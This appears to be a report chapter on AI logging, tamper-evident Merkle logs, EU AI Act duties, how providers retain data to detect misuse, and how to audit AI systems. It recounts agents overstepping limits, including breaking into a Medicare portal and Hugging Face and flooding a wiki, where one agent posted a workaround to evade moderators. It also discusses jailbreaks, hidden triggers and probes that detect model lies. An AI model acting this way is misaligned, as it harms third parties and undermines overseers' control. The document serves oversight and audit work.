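Suppose the garage disputes the payment, and the insurer wants to prove to a court that record 48,213 was in the log whose hash the regulator holds. With a simple chain, the court would need all the later records to recalculate their hashes, and most of those records concern other customers.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each record, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It keeps pairing and hashing the results until only one hash, the root, is left. The insurer deposits the root with the regulator.

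With eight records, the first round of pairing leaves four hashes, the next leaves two and the last leaves the root. To prove that record 3 belongs to the set, the insurer gives the court that record and the hashes of record 4, the pair 1 and 2, and the group 5 to 8. The court hashes record 3, combines the result with the first of these hashes, combines that result with the second, and combines that with the third. If the final result equals the deposited root, record 3 was in the set. The court does not see any other record during this check.

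Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof that a record belongs to the set. For a set of 1,048,576 (2^20) records, 20 hashes are enough. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes.

Web browsers already depend on logs built as Merkle trees. Under a system called Certificate Transparency, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities enter their certificates in public logs of this kind. The owner of a domain can search the logs for certificates that somebody obtained in its name without permission. A log's operator can also prove that a newer version contains everything in an older one, and a company could use the same kind of proof to show a regulator that it has only added records.

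A Merkle proof shows only that a record is in the set, so a company could prove that a record that helps its case exists and leave out the next one, which shows that a manager overrode a warning. An investigator should therefore ask for all the records of an event and check them against the record numbers and the chain of delegation.

### The European Union's logging duties

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must help people identify when the system may pose a risk or has been substantially modified. It must also help the provider monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor it in use.

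Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires deployers to do so, for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Each has to keep only the logs under its own control. In the insurance example, the provider might hold the model's outputs, the insurer the approvals, and the bank the payments. An investigator would then need a shared identifier, such as the record number, to link them.

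These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but that summer the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts.

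Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify which fields the log must contain for most high-risk systems. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera to a watch list, the log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. This is enough to work out how often the matches were wrong, but not how often the system failed to recognise somebody on the list, because the minimum leaves out inputs that produced no match. Article 12 also doesn't mention tamper evidence, so a provider could apparently comply with a log that its own staff can edit without leaving a trace.

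Technical standards should fill in some of the detail. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) describes the international standard as a set of common capabilities and requirements for AI logs, with an information model (a shared structure for the records). Its abstract says companies should use the standard with a risk management system, so the events a company records will depend partly on which risks it has identified. This is reasonable for known risks, but companies may not foresee others. Before June, for example, OpenAI might not have listed the risk of an agent breaking into a statistics portal.

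A companion European standard, EN 18229-1, is to become a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so companies that follow it will be able to presume they meet the corresponding legal requirements. According to a summary by VDE, a German engineering association, the draft covers which events to record, which events deployers need for monitoring, and special provisions for remote biometric identification. It also distinguishes changes inside the system, such as in its performance, from changes outside it, such as in its users.

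*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had just become a final draft and that EN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. An earlier CEN-CENELEC catalogue entry gave 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970. If that date holds, companies will have less than six months to adapt their systems before the first duties apply.

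The Act probably wouldn't have required OpenAI to log the Medicare break-in, even if it had happened in Europe after 2027. An internal agent that looks up figures on medical spending doesn't fit any of the Act's high-risk uses. The Act ties the logging duty to a system's intended purpose, but an agent with internet access can cause harm far outside that purpose.

### Testing a log

An organisation can test a log before needing it as evidence. The usual measures are coverage, completeness, time to detection, and whether a third party can reconstruct an event from it.

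Coverage is the share of relevant kinds of action that the log is meant to record. To measure it, the organisation lists everything an agent can do with its tools and checks which actions leave a record. This is difficult when the agent has a terminal, because one command can start a program that does many other things. The organisation should then supplement the terminal log with records from the network and the systems the agent reaches.

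Completeness is the share of covered actions that left a full record. OpenAI's customer audit logs became incomplete in November 2025, when the company split up a piece of software and forgot a setting in one of the new parts. That part then stopped sending records to the logs, which customers use to track changes to their accounts. An unrelated fault had disrupted the alerts on the log, and OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of records. It discovered the problem on 19 February 2026, when customers complained, and fixed the cause in under two and a half hours.

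The gap affected 18 types of event, including the creation of API keys and the addition of users. OpenAI could reconstruct some of the records from other databases, but it permanently lost the field that identified who had acted and from which network address. For some kinds of change, it could recover only the latest one. An investigator might therefore learn that a company's account gained a new key in January, but not who created it.

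A hash chain wouldn't have revealed this gap, because the missing events never reached the log and the chain would have been intact without them. Detecting the gap requires a second source. For example, a customer could have compared the number of keys in its account with the number of records of new keys. OpenAI has since added alerts for unexpected drops in the number of each type of event, and stores the identity of the person or program responsible for each event in a second place.

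Organisations can also plant test actions and count how many the log records. If it records all of 1,000 random test actions, the organisation can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 0.3% of actions, since a log that missed 0.3% would record all 1,000 only about 5% of the time. For agents that take ten million actions a month, a 0.3% miss rate could still mean up to 30,000 missing records a month. Random tests are also poor at finding a fault like OpenAI's, which wiped out all events of particular types. It is better to test every type separately and repeat the tests after each software change.

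Time to detection is the time between an event and the moment someone responsible learns of it. In the Medicare case it was at most 55 days, from 18 June to 12 August, and OpenAI took another 29 days to send its email. Average detection times make an organisation look faster than it is, because they leave out events it hasn't detected yet. Planted incidents avoid this problem, since the tester knows when each one happened and can count those that nobody noticed.

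The date of detection will also matter legally if Australia makes reporting compulsory. A government review recommended that it consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), and the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had already told a parliamentary inquiry that the company would support a mandatory scheme. Under a 72-hour limit, like the EU's for breaches of personal data, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in by 15 August at the latest, and possibly earlier, because the published timeline gives only the date by which its staff had documented it. A company has to log who opened the records of an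 incident, and when, to establish when the time limit starts.

For the last measure, the organisation can give the log to someone who wasn't involved, ask them to reconstruct a planted event, and compare their account with what the testers did. In 2026, outside researchers had to try to reconstruct a real event without OpenAI's logs. Agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They could even see that when moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround to a backup page for the others.

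The edit history was useful because the wiki kept it independently of OpenAI, but it covered only what happened on the wiki. It didn't show what task the agents had, which model they ran on or whether anyone at OpenAI was watching. Fortune (2026) reported that the activity stopped abruptly after people or entities tied to known OpenAI addresses visited the site. The researchers inferred that OpenAI's employees had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. That seems plausible, but to confirm it they would need OpenAI's own log, showing when somebody gave the order to stop.

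## Log retention, privacy and the detection of misuse

Many of OpenAI's business customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep prompts or responses after it has processed a request. For these customers, OpenAI has no records like those that revealed the Medicare break-in. Safeguard classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but they can't compare it with the same customer's earlier requests.

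Some attacks are visible only when separate conversations or requests are compared. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one about remote access or which security tools can detect it. A computer security student might have had either conversation. A thief who has stolen a bank's API key is just as hard to spot from one request, because the bank's own programmers send similar requests all day.

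Banks, hospitals and law firms have good reasons to object if a provider wants to keep their records. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a company that lets a new supplier store its data must notify its own customers and update contracts. Many companies also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. The GDPR lets a supplier store personal data under a suitable contract, so CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the problem when it claims that storing such data violates the regulation. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* is probably more accurate in calling such storage "awkward to sign off".

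### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days. The rule covers Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, on every platform that offers them. Consumers noticed no change because Anthropic already kept their data.

Anthropic wanted to catch attacks such as best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. A provider could probably catch a crude version without storing any text, by counting how many of an account's requests its filters block. But if every request in an espionage campaign looks harmless, none will trigger a filter, so the provider needs stored text to detect the campaign.

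By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored text. If an automated system flags a conversation, one of a small set of approved reviewers may open it, and a log that the reviewer can't alter records the access. Eligible customers can see these records. The sample record in Anthropic's *Access Transparency* includes the reviewer's department, the reason for the access and a leaf number in a transparency log, which suggests a Merkle tree. The records cover only access by people, so a customer can't tell from them how often software has scanned its conversations. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists a retention period of six years for the feed that contains these records, much longer than for the conversations.

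Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argues for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" but does not explain why that should be 30 days. The Medicare case suggests that 30 days can be too short. If OpenAI had deleted its agents' runs after 30 days, it would have lost the record of the break-in on 18 July, several weeks before its staff documented it. But keeping data longer also increases the amount a thief can steal.

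Many regulated companies couldn't use the new models under this rule, and customers complained on social media. In an August risk report, Anthropic conceded that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt a similar one, but called it "essential" for catching attacks that span many requests. About a week later, OpenAI announced that it wouldn't do so.

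### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing on 19 August. The customer's prompts and responses stay in storage that the customer controls, and software analyses related interactions together. When the software detects possible misuse, the customer gets a full alert, but OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the suspected misuse. OpenAI's staff use this information to decide whether to act against the account. The customer investigates using its own records and can share some of them with OpenAI to appeal. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the content, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.

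Zero data retention has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its filters flag as possible child sexual abuse material, and people review them, because US law requires the company to report such material. OpenAI's current terms also let it withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models. It can move them to "Private Retention", under which it may store flagged content and a sample of requests, but people may read these only if the law requires it. If OpenAI keeps only a sample of requests, its software could miss the harmless-looking parts of an attack. For severe risks, OpenAI can impose "Safety Retention", which lets its staff read flagged content. It must first notify the customer in writing, which would alert a customer who is misusing the model.

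In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads work on private infrastructure at OpenAI, discusses two techniques that could let software read text that its operator can't. With confidential computing, a processor decrypts the text only inside a protected area that the machine's operator can't look into. With remote attestation, the chip signs a hash of the program running there, so a customer can check that it is the agreed program. Tetali lists software updates among the remaining difficulties, because every update changes the hash and somebody then has to establish that the new program is as private as the old one.

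### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September and opened a public beta on 23 November. In the meantime, it gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1. For nearly three months, Anthropic therefore went without monitoring these customers in the way it had called essential in August. Presumably it judged the risk tolerable for large companies it knew, but it also had a strong commercial reason.

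The 30-day rule still applies in the new system, but the customer now keeps the data. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), encrypted records go to the customer's own cloud account and may include prompts, responses and the model's reasoning. The reasoning is useful because, as OpenAI notes, monitors are more reliable when a model writes out its intentions. For example, an agent's reasoning may reveal a plan to get round a restriction while its commands look routine.

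The customer holds the encryption keys. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, does "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored data. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" that lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but not their text. Anthropic also gets an alert but has no access to the content. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's security team then reviews the transcripts and reports back.

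This may be difficult because, according to Exame, the customer's staff can't directly read the stored safety records either. Unless Anthropic provides a way to open them, the staff will need their own copy of the conversation. The system covers only requests made through Anthropic's standard Messages API, and doesn't automatically extend to uploaded files, batch results or sessions of Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service.

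| Party | 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing, with customer storage | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Switches on retention; may hold the keys if eligible | Stores the content and investigates alerts | Stores the content for 30 days, holds the keys, investigates alerts and reports back |
| Monitoring software | Reads stored prompts and outputs together | Reads related interactions together | Scans stored prompts, outputs and possibly reasoning |
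| Provider's staff | A few approved reviewers can read flagged content | See an alert's category and severity, and decide whether to act | See information about the alert, but no content |
| Cloud company | Stores the data if the customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud | Hosts the storage if the customer rents it | Hosts the storage; on Bedrock and Google Cloud, also runs the safeguards |

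### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a model handles 10 million sessions in a month and one in 100,000 is malicious, which makes 100. The software catches 95% of the malicious sessions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones. It then produces 95 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so less than 1% of alerts are real. In general, if p is the share of sessions that are malicious, s the share of those that the software catches, and f the false-alarm rate, then

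share of alerts that are real = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

These numbers are assumptions, but any search for something this rare has the same problem. Catching all 100 malicious sessions would barely help, because false alerts would still outnumber real ones by about 100 to one. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.00095%, or one harmless session in 105,000.

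Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers check the alerts themselves. A bank with 100,000 sessions a month would get about 100 false alerts for each real one, and its staff might well stop reading them carefully. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, a month's alerts would take almost 1,700 hours.

A second stage of review would reduce the number of alerts that people have to check. If a slower, more capable model reads every alert, dismisses 99% of the false ones and keeps 90% of the real ones, people have to check about 185 alerts, of which 85 or 86 are real. However, the system then misses 14 or 15 malicious sessions instead of five. These figures assume that the second model makes different mistakes from the first. If the same innocent phrases cause false alerts in both, the second model will dismiss far fewer false alerts.

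Linking sessions by account helps even more. Suppose the 10 million sessions come from 500,000 accounts with 20 sessions each, and the 100 malicious sessions all come from five of these accounts. If the software raises an alert only when at least three of an account's sessions look suspicious, it will almost certainly still catch all five attackers. If false alarms were random, fewer than one honest account would trigger an alert on average.

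But false alarms keep hitting the same people, those whose honest work looks dangerous, such as security testers and toxicologists. If there are 50 such accounts, and each sets off the filter in a fifth of its sessions, about 40 of them will reach three flagged sessions. About one alert in nine will then be real. This is still far better than one in a hundred, and reviewers have about 45 accounts to check instead of 10,000 sessions.

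The assumed 95% is probably too high for the attacks that motivated the retention rule, since their individual sessions look harmless. To catch these attacks, the software has to compare the content of sessions, not just count suspicious ones, and it can link only records that it can read together. An attacker with stolen keys from ten companies might run two sessions through each. If Anthropic held all the records, its software could compare all 20 sessions. If each company's records were in a separate cloud account under separate keys, a scan may cover only two. Anthropic might still notice ten similar alerts, but only if two sessions were enough to trigger each one.

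### When the customer is the misuser

Under both new systems, customers investigate their own alerts. This works well when the misuser is a thief with a stolen key or an employee acting alone, because the company wants to stop them too, but badly when the company's management is behind the misuse. A security firm that secretly breaks into its clients' competitors could plausibly report each alert as a false alarm, since most alerts probably are, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could check the report against the transcripts.

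If a provider suspended customers for having many severe alerts, without reading the transcripts, it would also suspend honest customers whose work resembles an attack. A better solution might be for an outside reviewer, bound by the customer's confidentiality rules, to read the transcripts that triggered severe alerts and tell the provider only whether each alert was justified. Banks already give outside auditors access to confidential records on similar terms.

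A dishonest customer that controls the storage could perhaps also delete records before the software scans them. The provider could guard against this by keeping a hash and a count of the records.

### Monitoring as surveillance of employees

Monitoring for misuse also means monitoring employees. People tell a chatbot things they wouldn't email to a colleague. An employee might describe a medical problem or ask for help with a complaint about her manager. Companies have long monitored their staff for insider threats and now want help doing the same for agents, as Anthropic notes, but this doesn't show that employees accept being monitored.

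Enterprise Frontier Safeguards seems less intrusive than having an employer read everyone's prompts. It scans for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and its alerts don't include the scanned text. The system doesn't stop an employer from keeping a separate, readable log, which the employer may need to investigate alerts. An employer that keeps one should limit it to security purposes and tell staff that it exists.

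The base-rate calculation also applies to alerts about employees. If fewer than one in a hundred alerts indicates real misuse, an alert is a reason to read the transcript but very weak evidence against the employee. A company that disciplined everyone with an alert would punish mostly innocent people, including many of its security staff.

### Nobody outside has tested the detection rates

In August, The Next Web noted that nobody outside OpenAI could yet check its claim that it traces patterns across interactions without staff reading them. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its data-retention terms now refer to one, but a company's description of its own system isn't an independent test. Remote attestation could support the privacy claim, but it wouldn't show how many attacks the software misses. No outsider appears to have published detection or false-alarm rates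 for either company's system.

Outsiders could measure how well a provider detects misuse without seeing any confidential text. With a customer's consent, testers could run 200 simulated attacks through the customer's accounts, spreading each attack over several sessions and weeks, and count how many trigger an alert. If 150 did, the detection rate for attacks of that kind would be about 75%, give or take six percentage points. The provider shouldn't know when the test takes place. Real attackers may use methods that the testers didn't think of, so the detection rate for real attacks could be lower.

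False alarms are easier to measure, because customers report the outcome of their reviews to Anthropic. The company could publish the share of alerts that customers confirmed, although dishonest or hurried reviewers would distort that figure.

### What threat reports can show

Developers publish threat reports about the misuse they find. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations, which Anthropic reported in September 2026. In that operation, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 targets and had broken the work into small tasks that looked innocent.

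These cases are good evidence that some attackers spread their attacks over many sessions, but weaker evidence for the 30-day rule, because Anthropic caught the 2025 group before the rule existed. It had presumably kept the records for that group's accounts, though.

Threat reports can't show how much misuse goes undetected, because they include only the misuse that the developer found. If a developer reports 100 operations, there may have been 105 in total or 10,000. An increase in reported operations from one year to the next could mean that misuse has grown or that detection has improved.

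Comparing two separate lists of attacks would give a rough estimate of how many go undetected. Suppose a provider's monitoring finds 60 attacks, the customers' own security teams find 40, and 20 of these are on both lists. The monitoring found half of the attacks that the security teams found. If it also found half of all attacks, there were 120 in total. The two lists together contain 80 different attacks, so about 40 were on neither. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some and checking how many of the next catch are marked.

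The estimate is correct only if the two methods find attacks independently. But both are likely to catch clumsy attackers and miss skilled ones, so the true number of missed attacks is probably higher than the estimate.

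## What an audit can establish

An audit is a structured examination of evidence against stated criteria. It is carried out by someone with a defined degree of independence and ends in a finding. Suppose a hospital has an AI agent that fetches patient records for staff, and the agent may open a record only if the person asking is treating that patient. That rule is the criterion, and the evidence is the agent's log and the hospital's list of who treats whom. The auditor comes from outside the department that runs the agent. She might find that two of the 3,000 openings she checked broke the rule.

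A capability evaluation measures what a system can do, such as how far a model gets through AISI's simulated company networks. There is no pass or fail until someone sets a threshold, after which the result can serve as evidence in an audit. Sharkey and colleagues count evaluations as a kind of auditing because they think many areas of AI safety have too few settled standards for strict compliance audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also defines auditing broadly, as using non-public information to verify leading developers' claims and to evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. Broad definitions are practical while standards are scarce, but they make it easier for a company to claim it passed an audit when the test had no pass mark.

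An audit, unlike monitoring, usually covers a past period. It can also examine the monitoring itself, for instance by checking whether staff read last year's alerts.

A certificate is a statement that an organisation met a standard when somebody examined it. It is usually based on an audit but contains much less information. It shows customers the standard and the expiry date, but probably not how many records the auditor read or which exceptions she found.

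### The model, the procedures and the record of use

An auditor can examine the model, the organisation's procedures, or the record of what people and agents did. Passing an audit of one is fairly weak evidence about the other two.

Suppose the hospital's model passes a test in which it refuses nearly all improper requests for records. The result is good evidence about the model in the configuration the auditor tested. It doesn't show that the hospital closes the accounts of staff who leave, and it may not hold for the same model in a different configuration. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model that can't carry out cyberattacks until someone adds the manual for an attack tool to its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator attaches to every request. Failing a model audit is also inconclusive, because a model that would open any record on request may do no harm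 if its account can reach only the records of the user's own patients.

An audit of procedures checks whether the hospital has sensible rules for granting access and whether staff follow them. Violations are less likely if the hospital passes, but it can pass even if a manager signs every access request on time without reading any of them.

An audit of usage records comes closest to showing whether anyone broke the rules. But if it finds no violations in a year, that doesn't show that the model would resist an attack nobody tried, or that the hospital's procedures were what prevented violations.

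Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging the risk of the whole from a correct finding about one part. An auditor may examine a company's safest product and miss a riskier system elsewhere. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal, so an accurate audit of ChatGPT could have missed it. A developer may also protect its public service well but store its model weights carelessly, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the service's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

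### What a random sample can prove

The hospital's agent opens two million records a year, far too many for an auditor to read. Suppose a share p of these openings break the rule, and the auditor picks n of them at random. Each pick misses the violations with probability 1 − p, so all n miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that she finds at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one record in 1,000 shows a violation, an auditor has a 63% chance of finding at least one violation in a random sample of 1,000 records and a 95% chance in a sample of 3,000. The size of the log hardly affects these chances as long as it is much larger than the sample, so even with a log of 20 million records, she would need to sample only about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

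An auditor who finds no violations in a sample can still put an upper limit on the violation rate, just as she can use planted test actions to put one on a log's miss rate. For a sample of n records, the 95% limit is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3/n. If she finds no violations in 3,000 records, she can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

In a log of two million openings, a rate of 0.1% means 2,000 violations. To bring the upper limit down to 20, the auditor would have to check 300,000 records and find no violations. A sample can support the claim that violations are rare, but it can't show that there were none. That may be enough for a rule against unnecessary glances at appointment times, but not for a rule against copying the whole patient database, where one violation would be a disaster.

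The formulas also require the auditor to pick individual records at random. Suppose one of 500 employees committed all 2,000 violations. A random sample of 3,000 records has a 95% chance of including at least one violation. If the auditor instead picks 50 employees at random and reads all of their records, about 200,000 in total, she has only a 10% chance of picking the violator.

### Hidden violations and missing records

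The auditor also has to recognise a violation when she reads one. A nurse who is curious about a neighbour might tell the agent that he is covering for a colleague, and the record would look normal. If the auditor recognises a share d of the violations in her sample, her chance of finding one falls to 1 − (1 − dp)ⁿ, and the upper limit she can put on the rate after a clean sample rises to 3/(dn). If she recognises half, then 3,000 records give her a 78% chance instead of 95%, and the limit doubles to 0.2%. If staff disguise every violation successfully, d is zero and a larger sample doesn't help.

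A larger sample doesn't help with missing records either. If the log omits 1% of openings and those include all the violations, the auditor could read the entire log and find nothing wrong. Tamper evidence doesn't reveal such gaps, so the auditor should also pick 3,000 openings from the patient-record system's own database and look for each one in the agent's log. Financial auditors do something similar when they start from delivery notes and check that each sale appears in the accounts.

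The auditor has to choose the sample, because a hospital that chose the records could leave out the bad ones. Brundage and colleagues list random sampling of logs and protected channels for whistleblowers among several safeguards against selective disclosure. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do.

Targeted sampling is more likely than random sampling to find a violation when violations are very rare and the auditor has a good idea of where to look. Suppose 200 of the two million openings break the rule, and 120 of those are among the 20,000 openings requested by staff who weren't on shift. A random sample of 3,000 from all the openings has a 26% chance of including a violation, while a random sample of 500 from the off-shift group has a 95% chance. But if those 500 records contain no violations, the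 auditor still knows nothing about the other 1.98 million openings, which contain 80. She therefore needs a targeted sample to find violations and a random sample of all openings to put an upper bound on their overall rate.

### How much access an auditor needs

Logs and interviews may be enough to audit use or procedures, but an auditor of a model must at least be able to query it. Outside investigators don't always get that access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that the researchers could address only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. By the definition above, this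 was an investigation rather than an audit, because the researchers had no standard to judge OpenAI against.

In January 2024, as far as the public knew, developers who let outsiders test their proprietary models gave them mainly black-box access, in which the auditor sends inputs and sees only the outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more. Grey-box access reveals some of a model's workings, while white-box access lets the auditor see its weights and internal computations and train it further. They also argued for "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to documents, training data and the results of the developer's own tests.

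Casper and colleagues argued that a model accepts too many possible inputs for an auditor to test them all, so she may miss rare failures, such as a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. When she gets a refusal, she can't tell whether it came from the model or a separate filter. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. With white-box access, the auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt make a forbidden answer more likely, instead of guessing. She can also train the model a little further to find out whether it has a dangerous skill that it normally doesn't show.

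Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, called black-box access the minimum for an informative audit. It works for any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and gives evidence about how the system will behave. They even called its results guaranteed to be faithful in this respect, but that is true only if the developer connects the auditor to the system that customers use and passes on its real answers. Apart from that claim, the two papers are compatible, since a minimum needn't be sufficient. Neither shows how much a given amount of extra access improves an audit.

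Developers resist deeper access mainly because it could expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggested letting auditors run any test they like but not copy the weights. AISI and Anthropic have tried evaluations inside protected hardware with a tool called PySyft, although Brundage and colleagues report that these trials involved only small systems that weren't in production.

### Access, queries and computing power

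Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from greater access, while also varying the number of queries and the auditor's computing power. They replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to do the auditor's task. The probe's number of parameters, the values adjusted in training, represented computing power. A neural network processes an input in successive layers, and the probe saw either the audited network's final output alone or also some of the layers before it, counting back from the output. They ran each combination 64 times.

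In one task, the probe estimated a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and gave the probe 4 to 100 queries per estimate. On a scale from 0 to 1, a larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Access to the classifier's inner layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected, because the gap is calculated from the outputs alone. An auditor of recruitment software could submit 5,000 test applications from each group, count the acceptances, and estimate the gap in acceptance rates with a standard error of at most one percentage point.

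Another task was to detect when the developer cheated by returning the model's response to a different input from the one requested. Goyal and colleagues used 1,500 small classifiers and chose as the substitute a similar input that led to the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They scored the probe by the probability that it rated a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. With only the final answers, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of how many queries or parameters it had. Access to the raw score behind each answer added 0.08 to the probe's score on average, the last inner layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. Beyond roughly 100 queries per model, more queries made little difference.

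These gains depend on how carefully the developer cheats. In a variant where the developer took the nearest input with the opposite answer, the raw score alone was enough to detect the cheating almost perfectly. The experiment also assumed that the inner layers shown to the probe were genuine, though they came from the wrong input. A developer willing to falsify answers might falsify these too, although that is harder to do consistently.

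The third task was to distinguish four language models' lies from their honest replies. The models, from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, had 24 to 72 billion parameters. They answered questions about whether simple statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The probe received the question and reply but not the instructions. The table gives the largest probe's average scores, where 0.5 is again chance and 1 is perfect.

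| What the probe could see | 100 example conversations | 3,000 example conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also a summary of word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the inner layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

On average, probes scored higher with 100 examples and one inner layer than with 3,000 examples and no inner layers. Deeper layers added little, and with 3,000 examples, making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035. Results varied between models, however. On Mistral's model, 3,000 examples without inner layers scored 0.88, compared with 0.85 for 100 examples with one inner layer. On Alibaba's Qwen, the corresponding scores were 0.88 and 0.98. If regulators base an access rule on one model, it could therefore be wrong for another.

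The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that weren't in their training data. With full access and 3,000 examples, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models lied by choosing a wrong option in a multiple-choice question about weapons or hacking, the probes for Meta's and Mistral's models scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than chance. For probes with access to inner layers, more training examples slightly worsened average performance on new kinds of lies, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to one kind of lie.

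Goyal and colleagues conclude that the resources can partly replace one another, so an auditor who is denied access might negotiate for more queries or computing power instead. Their results support this only in some cases. More examples made up for missing layers on Mistral's model, but in the cheating task no number of queries could replace the raw score. In the fairness task, access hardly mattered, so there was little to trade. An auditor should therefore choose her access to suit what she wants to find out. Black-box access with plenty of queries is probably enough to measure a difference in outcomes, but not to catch a developer that falsifies them.

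The classifiers in the fairness and cheating tasks were tiny, with five input features each, and real systems may behave differently. In all three tasks, the researchers trained the probes on examples whose right answers they already knew. An auditor seldom has thousands of replies that she knows to be lies, and if she had to collect them from the model under audit, the developer might influence what she got. About half of the test replies were lies, but lies may be so rare in ordinary use that most of the replies flagged by even a probe with a score of 0.98 would be honest. The experiments also didn't cover weights or further training, so they don't test Casper and colleagues' argument about finding hidden skills.

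### Grading the assurance

Two auditors can report the same finding but have very different grounds for it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much a reader can rely on an audit of a leading developer. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and cost | Main access | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a system, with filters on and off; company statements | Any deliberate concealment; undisclosed systems |
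| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Partial view of internals; samples of training and test logs; staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
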